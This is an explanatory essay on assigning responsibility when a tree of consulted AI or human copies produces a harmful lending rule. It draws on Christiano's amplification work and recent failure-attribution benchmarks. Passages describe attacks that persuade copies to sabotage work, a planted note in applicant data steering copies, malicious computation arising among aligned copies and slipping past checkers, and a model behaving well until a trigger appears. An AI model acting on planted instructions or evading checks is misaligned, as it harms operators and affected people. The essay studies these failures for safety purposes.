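# Locating responsibility for a malign answer produced by many consulted copies

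## Consultation trees, malign answers and missing responsibility

A consultation tree is a way of answering a question that is too large for one mind. One copy of a person or an AI model, called the root copy, receives the question and asks other copies smaller parts of it, and they may do the same in turn. Each copy returns its answer to the copy that asked, and the root copy assembles the final reply. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their operators want, have proposed such trees as a model of how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves.

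Suppose a tree returns a harmful answer although every copy in it dealt with its own small question in good faith. Some people would call the answer malign, meaning that it works towards something incompatible with what the people it serves want, and others would call it a mistake. Either way, it is unclear whether responsibility for the harm lies with one copy, all of them, the tree as a whole, or the people who built and used it. Philosophers have studied closely related problems about government officials since at least 1980, and about autonomous machines since the 2000s.

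### Copies consulting copies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, described the purest version of the tree in 2016. In it, a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he could use the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. Christiano gave the process the recursive name HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He offered it as a precise stand-in for a person's enlightened judgement, but conceded that it had many problems.

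The process ends and produces a result if Hugh answers what he can and splits the rest into smaller questions. If he passes every question on unchanged, the copies form an endless chain in which nobody does any work. A copy trying to prove a mathematical conjecture might decide that he could do it given three lemmas, hand each lemma to a separate copy, and get back a proof or a report of failure from each. With ten subquestions per copy and ten levels, the tree holds more than a billion copies, each with its own question and its own view of the case.

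Nobody can run HCH as Christiano defined it, but a training method called iterated amplification approximates it. A human answers questions with the help of several copies of the current model, and the model then learns to imitate this team's answers. If all goes well, repeating these two steps enough times produces a model that answers roughly as an enormous team of copies of the human would. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the most direct version imitative amplification.

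The evidence that this works is old and limited. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tried the method on five toy algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a small network, with a hand-coded program in place of the human. The models learned the tasks, but the result does not show whether people can break up real problems in the same way. Training discards the tree, and the finished model will generally not follow the tree's steps. An investigator who wants to question individual copies therefore needs a tree that ran, either to produce the answer or to generate the training data.

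### Why each copy sees so little

Part of the reason is that a question often arrives with a lot of material, such as a hundred-page design document and a request to name the largest risks in it. Christiano and colleagues let the human look at small parts of this material as needed. They hope that the questions break down into pieces that depend on less and less of it, until each piece requires only a few isolated facts. An independent copy answers each piece.

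Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* gives a stranger reason, which concerns security. He defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes a copy stop cooperating with the person it serves, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the work. Adding more copies gives no protection because all copies respond to the same input in the same way, so an argument that persuades one copy to sabotage the work will persuade every copy that reads it.

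Christiano proposes keeping every question too simple to contain an attack. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on a single copy. If the tree can split any question of complexity k_A or more into pieces that all fall below k_A, no piece can contain an attack. Corrupting the tree then takes a more complex input than corrupting one copy, and building trees out of trees raises the required complexity again.

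The argument needs a measure of complexity, and Christiano provisionally uses k(Q) = −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that a certain random process produces question Q. Half the time, the process generates a larger question and picks one of the subquestions that arise in answering it. A subquestion that could have come from many different parents is therefore probable, and so counts as simple. For example, "When did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If each question has N subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as no possible parent has more than 1/(2N) of the total probability. With N = 16, each subquestion must omit about five bits of information about its parent, which means at least 32 equally likely parents remain possible.

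Christiano is sure that this exact definition is wrong and expects a better one to replace it. The idea behind it still implies that a subquestion is safe to the extent that the copy answering it cannot guess what it is for, so the design keeps copies ignorant on purpose. This matters a good deal for responsibility, because a copy that cannot tell what its answer is for may be unable to tell whom the answer will hurt. In strict versions, each copy sees very little. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would include no attack, but quite unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰. A copy limited to 100 million possible inputs sees roughly ten words of ordinary English at a time. He accepts that the tree loses abilities as a result. For example, it will translate a French sentence worse than a single translator would, because no copy reads the whole sentence.

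Christiano also grants that a group of copies can go wrong even when every member behaves well. Suppose one copy answers "What does the user want?" with a description of the user's values, and another works out which behaviour is best according to that description. Both steps look innocuous, but together they produce a system that pursues the description, including any errors in it, though no copy decided to build such a system. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's programme, gives a more everyday example in which an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing views, and another group, which does not understand how views relate to revenue, competently increases them by counting every view three times.

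Companies and ministries also fail in this way. Investigators can look for ambition, rivalry or a wish to hide bad news in a company, but they may find none of these in a consultation tree. Christiano and colleagues list the absence of office politics and conflicting preferences among the advantages of working with copies that have learned only to solve the problem in front of them. That absence also removes one of an investigator's usual leads, since no copy stood to gain from the harm.

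### A lender asks for a rule

In this invented case, a lender asks a consultation tree for a loan-approval rule that will raise profit by 10%. The root copy, R, consults two other copies. P lists the facts about applicants that predict repayment, including postcode. S picks the most profitable rule based on those facts. Five checkers, C1 to C5, then vote only on whether the rule is technically sound, and a majority decides. All five vote yes, and R sends the rule to the lender.

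| Copy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| R | What acceptance rule would raise profit by 10%? | The rule, which R sends to the lender |
| P | Which facts predict repayment? | A list that includes postcode |
| S | Which rule over those facts is the most profitable? | The rule |
| C1 to C5 | Is the rule technically sound? | Yes, from all five |

The rule excludes a minority by postcode. In the example, this is unlawful by stipulation, so the details of any country's lending law don't matter. No copy intended the exclusion or saw who lives where. The copies may be runs of one person's mind, as in Christiano's thought experiment, or runs of one AI model.

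As in the YouTube example, S optimises for a goal with an incomplete view of what that goal affects. This case is harder, because anyone who looked at the triple-counted views would see that something was wrong, whereas a list of accepted and rejected postcodes looks like ordinary lending until somebody compares it with a map of where the minority lives.

### What "responsible" can mean

The question of who is responsible for the exclusion may have several meanings. The moral philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own separates them. Kiener (2024) discusses this case in *AI and Responsibility*, adding the assumption that the driver neither intended nor could have foreseen the accident.

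The driver is causally responsible for the death because his driving contributed to it, but this implies no judgement of him. He is not blameworthy, because he drove with care. He might still be liable, meaning that he must pay compensation or bear some other sanction. Under strict liability, as Kiener explains the legal term, a person can owe compensation or even be convicted merely for performing a certain act, whatever his state of mind and even if he proves that he took every precaution. Before he drove, he also had a forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty assigned in advance to see to it that something does or does not happen. His duty, like every driver's, was to guard against accidents.

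In their book on responsibility in groups, the philosophers of technology Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart distinguish five normative meanings of "responsibility". According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern what has already happened, while obligation and virtue are forward-looking. Causal responsibility is not on their list because it is not a normative notion.

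Much confusion about cases like the lender's comes from switching between these meanings. S's choice of rule may have contributed to the exclusion even if S does not deserve blame for it. A court can order the lender to compensate the rejected applicants without finding out which copy's answer made the difference. And even if nobody deserves blame, it may still be true that somebody should have had the job of comparing the rule with a map.

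Blameworthiness is the most demanding of the four, requiring agency, control, relevant knowledge and a wrong done. Agency is the capacity to act for reasons, which a storm lacks. Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps* that when a storm destroys a house and everyone has made reasonable efforts to limit the damage, all sides in the philosophical debate agree that no one is morally responsible, even if the owner wants someone to be. A copy of Hugh is an agent if Hugh is, but it is much less clear whether a single run of an AI model is one.

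Control means that the agent acted without compulsion and could have done otherwise. The knowledge condition is harder to define because it has to specify what the agent must have known. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists several candidates, namely that the agent is doing the thing in question, that the act is wrong or has features that make it wrong (such as harming others), that there is an alternative, or that a certain consequence could follow. In the lender's tree, P had some of this knowledge but not all of it. P knew that it was listing postcode as a predictor, but it did not know where the minority lives, so it could not have known from the facts in front of it that a rule built on postcode would exclude them. Finally, wrongdoing means that the agent did something it ought not to have done or failed to do something it had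 a duty to do.

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist who has written on failures in public administration, uses a shorter list. *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson 2014) holds that a person is responsible for an outcome insofar as his acts or omissions are a cause of it and he did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. This definition combines the causal question with the moral one, which is convenient for officials whose part in a decision is on record. For a consultation tree it is safer to keep the two questions separate, because it may be clear that a copy helped cause the answer but seriously doubtful that the copy is fit to be blamed.

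### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Thompson also gave the problem of many hands its classic statement, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He wrote that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for the result. Some officials may still be responsible on this view, even if they are hard to identify. He also thought that the usual responses distort the idea of responsibility. The hierarchical response holds whoever is at the top responsible, which in the lender's tree would be R, while the collective response holds the whole group responsible. Thompson preferred to keep looking for personal responsibility, based on what each official caused and willed.

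Van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart use the same name for something narrower. On their definition, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, the problem arises only where one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any of the individuals responsible for it. If an investigator established that C3 had every reason to ask about the map and chose not to, Thompson's difficulty would have been real until that finding, but the problem in the stricter sense would never have existed, because one could reasonably have held C3 responsible all along. The stricter definition also assumes, as Thompson's wording does not, that one can reasonably hold the collective responsible. That is plausible for a ministry or a bank, but far from obvious for eight copies that came together to answer one question.

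Neither definition was made for a tree of copies that share one disposition. Thompson's officials are different people, with different training and reasons for acting, whereas the five checkers are copies that received the same question about the same rule. Their five yes votes may be five contributions or one contribution made five times, so even the number of hands involved is debatable.

A responsibility gap is a harm done through an autonomous machine for which no person seems to meet the conditions of responsibility, usually because nobody had enough control over the machine or could foresee what it would do. Whether such gaps exist is disputed. Da Silva defines them more broadly, as any case, with or without a machine, in which leading theories let us attribute less responsibility than we strongly intuit someone ought to bear.

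Thompson's version of the problem of many hands involves too many candidates for responsibility, whereas a responsibility gap arises when no candidate is fit to bear it. The two can occur together. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues, 2011), which uses climate change as its example, proposes defining many hands as a kind of gap in the distribution of responsibility. Da Silva thinks that the two overlap only partly, and points out that some gaps involve very few people, such as a committee of three. Many small contributions to a large harm can also produce a gap. Thompson argues that after a disaster on the scale of a large oil spill, the harm may exceed the sum of the blame that each individual deserves.

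The lender's case has many hands in Thompson's sense, because eight copies took part and no single copy gave all the answers that led to the exclusion. Whether it also has a responsibility gap depends on facts about people, such as whether anyone at the lender or among the tree's developers could have foreseen the exclusion and had the power to stop it. A full record of what each copy asked and saw would do much to resolve the problem of many hands, but it would not close the gap if no copy and no person meets the conditions for blame.

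## Deciding whether the answer was malign or mistaken

An investigator reading the record of the lender's tree has to decide early whether the exclusion was a mistake or the result of a wrong aim, because the two need different repairs. If the tree made a mistake, it needs more competence, such as better data or more careful checking. If it was working towards the wrong thing, more competence may make matters worse. A more capable S with richer data on applicants would find an even more profitable rule, and that rule might shut out the minority more completely. The repair would then have to change what the tree aims at.

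No copy meant harm, but the answer could still be malign rather than mistaken, because a process can work steadily towards a bad result without anybody in it wanting that result.

### Benign, malign and aligned

Christiano uses "malign" to mean just "actively optimizing for something bad". Optimising here means searching through options and keeping those that score best by some standard. A process that does not optimise for a bad standard is benign, however much damage it causes. He accepts that a benign AI could blow up the world through incompetence. He also compares a benign system to a window, which does not protect the person behind it from a sight that would drive him mad.

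One critic objected that an AI cannot be benign if it leads the person in charge of it to false conclusions about his own values. Christiano replied that he would still call it benign if it was trying to support that person's thinking in the way the person wanted, even if that thinking then went badly.

His 2018 definition of alignment makes a similar distinction. An AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, so the definition covers its motives but not its knowledge or ability. An assistant who buys apples because he believes his employer likes them is aligned even if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned assistant may also overlook a side effect because he doesn't know enough about the world, or notice it but not realise that his employer would mind. P and S were like the assistant who overlooks a side effect, since neither knew where the minority lives.

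"Benign" and "aligned" still differ. A window is benign but not aligned with anyone, because it isn't trying to do anything. Christiano notes that talk of alignment stops making much sense for systems with very little ability. A copy of Hugh can always try to help, but a small model that averages a list of incomes may be more like the window.

"Malign" and "mistaken" also depend on whose wishes count. The tree serves the lender but harmed applicants. This example assumes the lender wants a lawful rule, so an unlawful exclusion goes against its wishes. If the lender had secretly wanted to keep the minority out, a tree that helped would have been aligned with its operator and would still have done something wicked.

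Christiano calls his definition of alignment extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system. He warns against equating a system's motives with the objective its developers trained it on. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people have an incentive to maximise their fitness. For the same reason, an investigator can't find out what S was trying to do by looking up how developers trained the model.

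### Three failures and four readings

The lending rule is easier to judge beside two other failures. In the first, a copy misplaces a decimal point when converting monthly default rates into yearly ones, and the lender turns away thousands of young applicants who would have repaid. In the second, a copy deep in a much larger tree returns a striking but false argument for treating some group of applicants as fraudsters. The copies above it find the argument convincing and pass it on, and the root copy acts on it. Any of the three failures could do as much harm as the others, so the size of the harm does not show which of them is malign.

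Someone who calls such an answer malign may mean any of four things, and they give different results.

| What "malign" is taken to mean | Arithmetic slip | Lending rule | Persuasive bad argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some copy intended the harm | No | No | No, if every copy believed the argument |
| The process worked towards a bad target, though no copy had that aim | No | Yes, if "profit, lawful or not" is a bad target | Yes, if the tree selects arguments for persuasiveness at the expense of truth |
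| The tree as a whole intended the harm | No | Only if a tree can have intentions | Only if a tree can have intentions |
| Someone outside planted the aim | No | No | Depends on where the argument came from |

The reading that requires an intending copy is the easiest to apply, and it would fit the lending rule if S had known about the minority and chosen the rule for that reason. Deception alone would not make the answer malign. If S had realised that the lender was about to break the law unknowingly, and had returned a deliberately useless rule to prevent this, S would have misled the lender to achieve something the lender wanted.

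The interpretation that the tree itself intended the harm depends on a disputed claim about group agents, which are collectives that form and act on their own judgements and aims. An investigator who relied on it would have to settle whether eight copies brought together for one question can intend anything as a group, and the repair has to be chosen before that can be settled.

A planted aim is a more practical possibility. Suppose somebody slipped a note into the applicant data claiming that a fraud ring operates from certain postcodes and that any sound rule must reject them. The copies might believe the note and act on it in good faith. Christiano counts an AI as benign even if it lets a hostile message through to its user, so the copies would be benign by his definition. The answer could still be malign, because it would carry out the aim of whoever wrote the note. To test whether the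 note caused the exclusion, the investigator can remove it, run the tree again and see whether the exclusion disappears.

On the remaining reading, a process works towards a bad target even though none of the copies had that aim. Most of the real disagreement is about this reading.

### How well-meaning copies miss the target together

The argument for taking it seriously appears in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. The FAQ asks why, if a single copy is aligned, anyone should trust a large group of copies to be aligned as well. It concedes that groups of aligned agents often behave in ways that can be described as non-aligned, and the YouTube example shows how.

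In that example, one group of agents turned the goal of more revenue into a goal of more views, and a second group pursued views without knowing why. Suppose the second group could either run an advertising campaign that raises both recorded views and revenue by 10%, or change the counter to record each view three times, which raises recorded views by 200% and revenue by nothing. A group that understood the purpose would choose the campaign, but the second group changes the counter because that is the better choice by the only standard it has.

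The trouble comes from combining a substitute goal with a thorough search. Views are a good guide to revenue across the options that people ordinarily consider, but a search for the most views goes beyond those options, and the most extreme results tend to be ones where views no longer predict revenue. Making the second group more skilful does not help, because it will find more of these results. Replacing its members with better-intentioned ones would not help either, because the current members already want to do what the operator asked but have an incomplete account of what that was.

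In the lender's tree, the requirement that the rule be lawful got lost in the same way. S's question did not mention the law, so S had no reason to reject a profitable but unlawful rule.

The original purpose is more likely to get lost in a longer chain. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* accepts that if one well-meaning assistant delegates to another, and so on for a hundred layers, the last may be working from an extremely distorted version of what the operator cares about. Christiano's proposed remedy is corrigibility, which here means that the assistant is extremely cautious about whether it is really helping. If it is unsure what the operator would approve of, it asks the copy or person overseeing it, who either answers confidently or passes the question up. This would help in many cases, but it depends on the assistant noticing that there is something to be unsure about, and a list of postcodes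 with repayment rates gives S little reason for doubt.

Christiano considers two other techniques important for keeping a group aligned, and they deal with different failures. Reliability amplification combines agents that answer correctly some of the time, say 80%, into a group that answers correctly with as high a probability as one likes. Security amplification keeps each copy's question too simple to contain an attack.

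If five agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of them is right about 94% of the time. Majority voting is therefore a good defence against an arithmetic slip. It doesn't help with the triple-counted views, because everyone in the second group correctly answers the wrong question. Security amplification doesn't obviously help there either, since no strange input disturbed anyone. How to make a group more capable without introducing misaligned behaviour was still an open question in Christiano's programme when the FAQ appeared.

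### Arguments that win by spreading

The persuasive bad argument needs a different explanation, because it can arise without any copy substituting another goal. The copies only have to choose among the answers other copies send them. Suppose each copy receives ten answers and passes on the one that seems most important. After six levels, the argument that reaches the root copy has been selected from a million. This is an excellent way to find good arguments if copies can reliably tell them from bad ones, but if a certain kind of bad argument tends to persuade the copies, the process will find that too.

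An argument can also spread more easily if it includes a request to pass it on. Critics of HCH have imagined a copy far down the tree that ignores its question and instead sends back an argument, along with a claim that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. A conscientious copy that believed this message would feel obliged to pass it up the tree.

Christiano considered a more extreme version of this worry, which the alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised in the Alignment Newsletter. Ideas that people are more likely to repeat become more common, a process called memetic selection. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ humans, this process should be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans. Since evolution produced creatures with their own aims, memetic selection in a tree of that size might similarly produce a malicious computation running "on top of" copies who are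 themselves aligned.

Christiano proposes having HCH inspect its own work as a defence. In the filtered version of the tree, a checker examines the transcript of how the tree reached a copy's answer before that answer goes up. The checker looks for the best argument that something is wrong with the transcript, then judges whether the transcript is problematic given that argument. It does this three times and takes a majority vote. If the vote goes against the transcript, the tree returns a blank symbol instead of the answer.

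Shah also gives a rough calculation, which assumes that any computation has a probability ε of turning malicious, regardless of its input or what happens elsewhere in the tree. The filtered version needs k times the resources, so each check goes wrong with a probability of about kε. A bad transcript gets through only if at least two of the three checks fail, which has a probability of about k²ε², ignoring a small constant factor. This is much lower than ε as long as k²ε is much smaller than 1. If ε is one in a million and k is 10, the risk falls to on the order of one in ten billion.

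The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently. This is doubtful for copies with the same disposition, because an argument that deceives one checker will probably deceive the other two. Shah recognises that inputs very likely to cause failure are the harder case. As he understands it, the hope is that only a small part of a malicious computation can be malicious, and that a tree too small to run the computation could detect that part. He found this section hard to follow and wanted a more concrete example of how malicious optimisation could arise on top of well-behaved humans.

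The worry about malign selection rests on an analogy with evolution and a tree that nobody could build. With ten subquestions per copy, a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ copies would have about a hundred levels. The lender's tree had only eight copies, so selection that strong can't explain the lending rule. It might explain a bad argument in a very large tree, but an ordinary mistake that many copies found plausible would be a simpler explanation.

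The defence assumes that if a malicious computation tries to break the tree, it "knows" in some sense why the attempt could work, and that a sufficiently well-informed tree would know this too. An investigator could therefore search the transcripts for reasoning about how to get past a checker or how to make a copy pass something on. The lender's tree would contain no such reasoning, because S worked out which applicants repay and did not need to work out how to get the rule past C1 to C5.

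### The case for calling it incompetence

Many people will think the lending rule was simply a mistake, since S lacked a fact that would have led it to choose a different rule. Christiano lists ignorance of a side effect among the errors an aligned assistant can make. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* similarly discusses an assistant that accidentally persuades its operator of something terrible while thinking only in ways the operator approves of. It treats this as a potentially severe problem, but no different in kind from what a very clever human assistant might do by accident, and Christiano's programme does not aim to prevent it.

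Calling such cases malign could also make the word meaningless, because any wrong answer is the best answer by some standard. The rule that rejected young applicants because of the misplaced decimal point would have been exactly right for a lender that wanted to avoid young people. If serving some bad target well is enough to make an answer malign, then every harmful error is malign, and an investigator learns nothing by calling one that.

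But a target has to explain more than a single answer. If the tree were working towards turning away the young, it would look for another way to do so after somebody corrected the decimal point. Instead, the rejections stop. Now suppose the lender deletes postcodes from the data. S is still looking for the most profitable rule, and it may find that telephone area codes, or distance from the nearest branch, predict repayment almost as well. The minority still lives in the same places, so the new rule excludes much the same people. If the lender deletes area codes too, S may turn to something else. Describing the tree as working towards profit, lawful or not, predicts this behaviour, while "S made a mistake about postcodes" does not.

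Finding a new route to an outcome doesn't seem to show that anything intended to reach it. A critic could point out that water also finds another way downhill when somebody blocks a channel, and nobody calls a river malign. But the repair doesn't depend on intention. A lender who keeps deleting columns from the data is like an engineer who treats each flood as a separate accident and keeps plugging gaps. An engineer who understands where the water is heading will dig it a new course instead.

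The exclusion was a by-product of a search for profit, and the reply does not show that the tree was aiming at it. If S found an equally profitable rule that treated the minority fairly, it would have no reason to prefer the unlawful one. If somebody had planted the aim of keeping the minority out, the tree might have given up some profit to achieve it. It is debatable whether a search for profit that ignores the law is "something bad" in Christiano's sense, and "misdirected" may describe the lending rule better than "malign". The rule still belongs with the failures that call for a change of aim, because a more capable S would not have fixed it.

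### A test by blocking the route

This suggests a test for an investigator who can rerun the tree. The investigator first runs it several times on the original question to measure how often the harm occurs. A chance slip usually won't recur. If the harm keeps occurring, the investigator blocks the route that led to it, without telling the copies why, and measures the rate again.

The second measurement needs a baseline, because a lender's rule might reject more of a poorer group than of a richer one even if nobody had searched for the most profitable rule. Suppose the original rule rejects 90% of minority applicants and 30% of everyone else, while a plain income threshold rejects 45% and 35%. If the new rule, without postcodes, rejects 85% and 31%, it is still excluding minority applicants by some other means. If it rejects about as many minority applicants as the income threshold does, the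 problem was probably confined to postcodes.

Two further changes help to identify the target. One is to offer the tree an equally profitable rule without the exclusion. If it accepts, the exclusion was a by-product, and if it refuses, something in the tree favours the exclusion for its own sake. The other is to restore the postcodes and give S the map and the relevant law. A copy of Hugh who cares about the law will then drop the rule, which would show that S was well-meaning but ignorant. The tree could still have been misdirected, because telling S about the law both corrects S's ignorance and changes what the whole tree is searching for.

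The test gives no verdict if the harm had only one possible route, because blocking that route ends the harm whether the process was aiming for it or stumbled into it. A habit can also look like a misdirected process. If every copy misplaces the decimal point when it converts a monthly rate, the same harm will turn up in another part of the tree each time somebody corrects an instance. But the habit will appear wherever there are rates to convert, including places where it does no harm or even helps the applicants, while a misdirected process will change its behaviour to get closer to the target. A handful of runs may be too few to tell the two apart.

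A persuasive bad argument is harder still to judge. If the investigator deletes it from one branch and it reappears in another in different words, that may only mean that the argument comes naturally to Hugh. A sound argument would reappear too, so the investigator has to establish separately that this one is bad, and then find out whether the copies kept passing it on after seeing good reasons to reject it.

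A process may also behave well throughout the test and badly later. In an example Shah calls silly, an AI might learn to behave well until it sees proof that somebody has factored RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Blocking and rerunning would not reveal this policy unless the investigator could convince the copies that somebody had done it. If training has discarded the tree and only the finished model remains, the investigator can still vary the questions put to that model, but will learn how it behaves now and may learn little about how the original tree went wrong.

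When the test is inconclusive, it is usually safer to restate the goal and its limits for the copies before making them more capable, because extra capability would help a misdirected tree reach the wrong target. If the failure was only a mistake, restating the goal takes some time and the mistake still needs fixing.

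## Reconstructing what each copy contributed

Restating the goal may repair the lender's tree, but it doesn't show where in the tree the goal was lost or which copies contributed to losing it. An investigator has to work out what each copy added to the harmful answer, which requires a record of the run and a rule for interpreting it. Developers of systems that combine several language models need the same two things to debug a failed run, and since 2025 they have tried to automate the work. The best methods usually identify the right agent, but on long runs they find the exact step little more than a third of the time.

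### What the record has to hold

For each copy, the investigator needs to know who asked it, what it saw, what it returned, and how much of that went further up the tree. The last of these is easy to forget. Suppose P had attached a warning that postcodes can reveal which group an applicant belongs to, and R had cut the warning when it passed the list to S. A record of answers alone would contain P's warning followed by S's rule, so S would seem to have ignored the warning. Only the question S received would show that the warning never reached it.

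*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides full records of this kind in a benchmark (a set of test cases with known answers) of 220 failed runs from three agent systems. For every step, the records include which agent acted, everything it received, what it produced and any exchange with outside tools. They also include the agents' instructions and the system's design. A small program between the agents and the language model copied each request and reply, so nobody had to rewrite the agents.

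Many records keep only what the agents produced. Chen and colleagues examined 184 failed runs from an earlier benchmark that did this, and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably say what went wrong. They also tested the loss on their own runs by hiding parts of the record from an automated investigator. With the full record, it found the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. With outputs only, it found the agent in 54% and the step in 17%. (The paper's headline gain of "up to 76%" is the relative improvement from 17 to 30.)

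Missing inputs are probably a bigger problem for a consultation tree than for these systems, because its designers deliberately withhold information from each copy. Five yes votes look careless if the reader assumes the checkers had a map of where the minority lives. They did not, but an investigator can establish that only from a record of what they saw.

### The earliest decisive error

Automated failure attribution means giving the record to a program, usually a language model, and asking which agent caused the failure and at which step. To define this task, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trajectory τ, which is the whole sequence of steps in a run, and an outcome Z(τ), which is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded.

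Replacing the step that agent i performed at time t with a correct one, and letting the run continue from there, gives a counterfactual trajectory τ′. If Z(τ′) = 0, the corrected run succeeds, and the original step was a decisive error. A run may contain several decisive errors, because a mistake can pass through many agents, each of which may have had a chance to stop it. By convention, the earliest decisive error is the root cause.

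To apply this to the lender's tree, assume that the majority vote binds R, and treat each copy's answer as one step.

| Step | Correction | Does the exclusion disappear? |
|---|---|---|
| P lists the facts | Leave out postcode and anything that could stand in for it | Yes |
| S picks the rule | Pick a lawful one | Yes |
| Any one of C1 to C5 votes | Vote no | No, the rule passes by four to one |
| R sends the rule | None available, because the vote binds R | No |

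P and S both committed decisive errors on this definition, and P came first, so P is the root cause.

P's question was which facts predict repayment, and postcode does predict it, so "error" is an odd word for what P did. The test finds places where a different answer would have prevented the harm, so it will sometimes pick out a copy that answered its own question correctly.

The verdict also depends on how large a correction the investigator allows. If the correction removes only postcode from P's list, S may use telephone area codes instead. The run then still fails, so P's list no longer counts as a decisive error and S becomes the root cause.

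The root cause also depends on how the investigator divides the record into steps. R asked its question before P answered, and a question that mentioned the law might have prevented the failure. If questions count as steps, R is the root cause. Researchers have no settled practice for dividing a record. Chen and colleagues found that the earlier benchmark had split a planning agent's choice of who should act next into several steps, which made the same kind of run look much longer than it did in their own data.

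### When a checker should have caught it

Chen and colleagues instead ask when the failure became inevitable, taking into account what each part of the system was meant to do. In their example, an agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier meant to catch such errors lets it through. They attribute the failure to the verifier because the run was recoverable until then.

The missed-check rule points to the lender's checkers only if catching the exclusion was their job. They were asked whether the lender's rule was technically sound. If the developers meant this to include whether the lender could lawfully use it, the checkers should have caught the exclusion, and the failure is theirs. P is then the culprit under the earliest-error rule and the checkers are the culprits under the missed-check rule, even though the record is the same. If "technically sound" meant only that the rule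 ran correctly on the data, the checkers missed nothing they were supposed to catch, and the failure goes back to P or S.

Wang and colleagues also consider later corrections, but they excuse an early error only if a later step actually corrected it, whereas Chen and colleagues excuse it if a later step should have done so.

Naming one checker is harder. Under Chen and colleagues' formal definition, responsibility lies with the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. If the checkers vote one after another, the third yes settles the majority, so C3 is the culprit only because it voted third. If they all vote at once, there is no such step. The benchmark also permits the investigator to treat the five checkers as a single component, but that doesn't settle how to divide the causal share among them.

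I find neither rule good enough on its own for assigning responsibility.

 

The missed-check rule respects the division of labour, since a copy that produces rough work for someone else to check may be doing what the design requires. But if a developer added a final checker with instructions to catch everything, every later failure would be the checker's under this rule, however bad the work it received. The earliest-error rule avoids this problem but ignores who was supposed to check the work. An investigator can record both P's list and the missed check, since the run could have gone differently at either point.

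### How often the methods are right

Most work in this area starts from Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in May 2025. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), it contains 126 failed runs from teams that a program assembled and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team with a fixed set of specialists. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Chen and colleagues report that in the original tests, the language model GPT-4o named the right agent a little over half the time and the right step about 13% of the time.

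Later methods give the model more structure. CHIEF, a method by Wang and colleagues, divides the run into subtasks and describes what success in each would have looked like. It works backwards through the subtasks that fell short, narrows the search to agents and then to steps, and checks whether each suspicious error began at the step where it appears or came from that step's inputs.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts where the failure becomes visible and traces the relevant information back to its sources. It then follows that path forwards, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. The two searches produce at most four possible causes, and a language model judges which repair would have prevented the failure.

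*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models without any such machinery. The table includes its result for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the other figures come from Liao and colleagues' comparison. All figures are percentages of runs.

| Method | Hand-designed team: agent | Hand-designed team: step | Automatic teams: agent | Automatic teams: step |
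|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Model reads the whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted directly | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |

On the automatic teams, a model that read the whole log at once found the step less often than random guessing would. CHIEF and EMFA did far better, but it is uncertain which of the two is more accurate. Wang and colleagues report 52.0% for CHIEF on those steps, which would put it ahead of EMFA.

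Claude Opus 5 did about as well on steps as EMFA, which ran on the much older GPT-4o, so better models may account for as much progress as better methods. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues seem to have tested on only 28 of the hand-designed team's runs, as their percentages for that team are all multiples of 1/28. If so, getting one more run right would raise a score by 3.6 points.

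The same study suggests that models may detect more than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open models to identify the failing step. With the best prompt, one model with 1.5 billion parameters found the step in 21% of the automatic teams' runs, while the classifier found it in 44%. They conclude that the model had the information but failed to express it. However, the classifier was trained on labelled runs, so some of the gap may exist because it learned patterns in how the experts chose their labels.

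Even people with the full record disagree about who was responsible. Chen and colleagues had three experienced developers label runs independently before discussing the doubtful ones. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A program that disagrees with the final label is therefore not always clearly wrong.

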